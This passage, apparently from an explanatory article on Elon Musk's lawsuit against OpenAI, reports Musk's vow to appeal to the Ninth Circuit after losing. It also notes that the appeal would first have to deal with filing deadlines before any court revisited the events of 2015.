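Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. There appears to be no public report that he has done so. An appeal would have to address the deadlines first, and a court would probably return to the events of 2015 only if Musk won on that issue.
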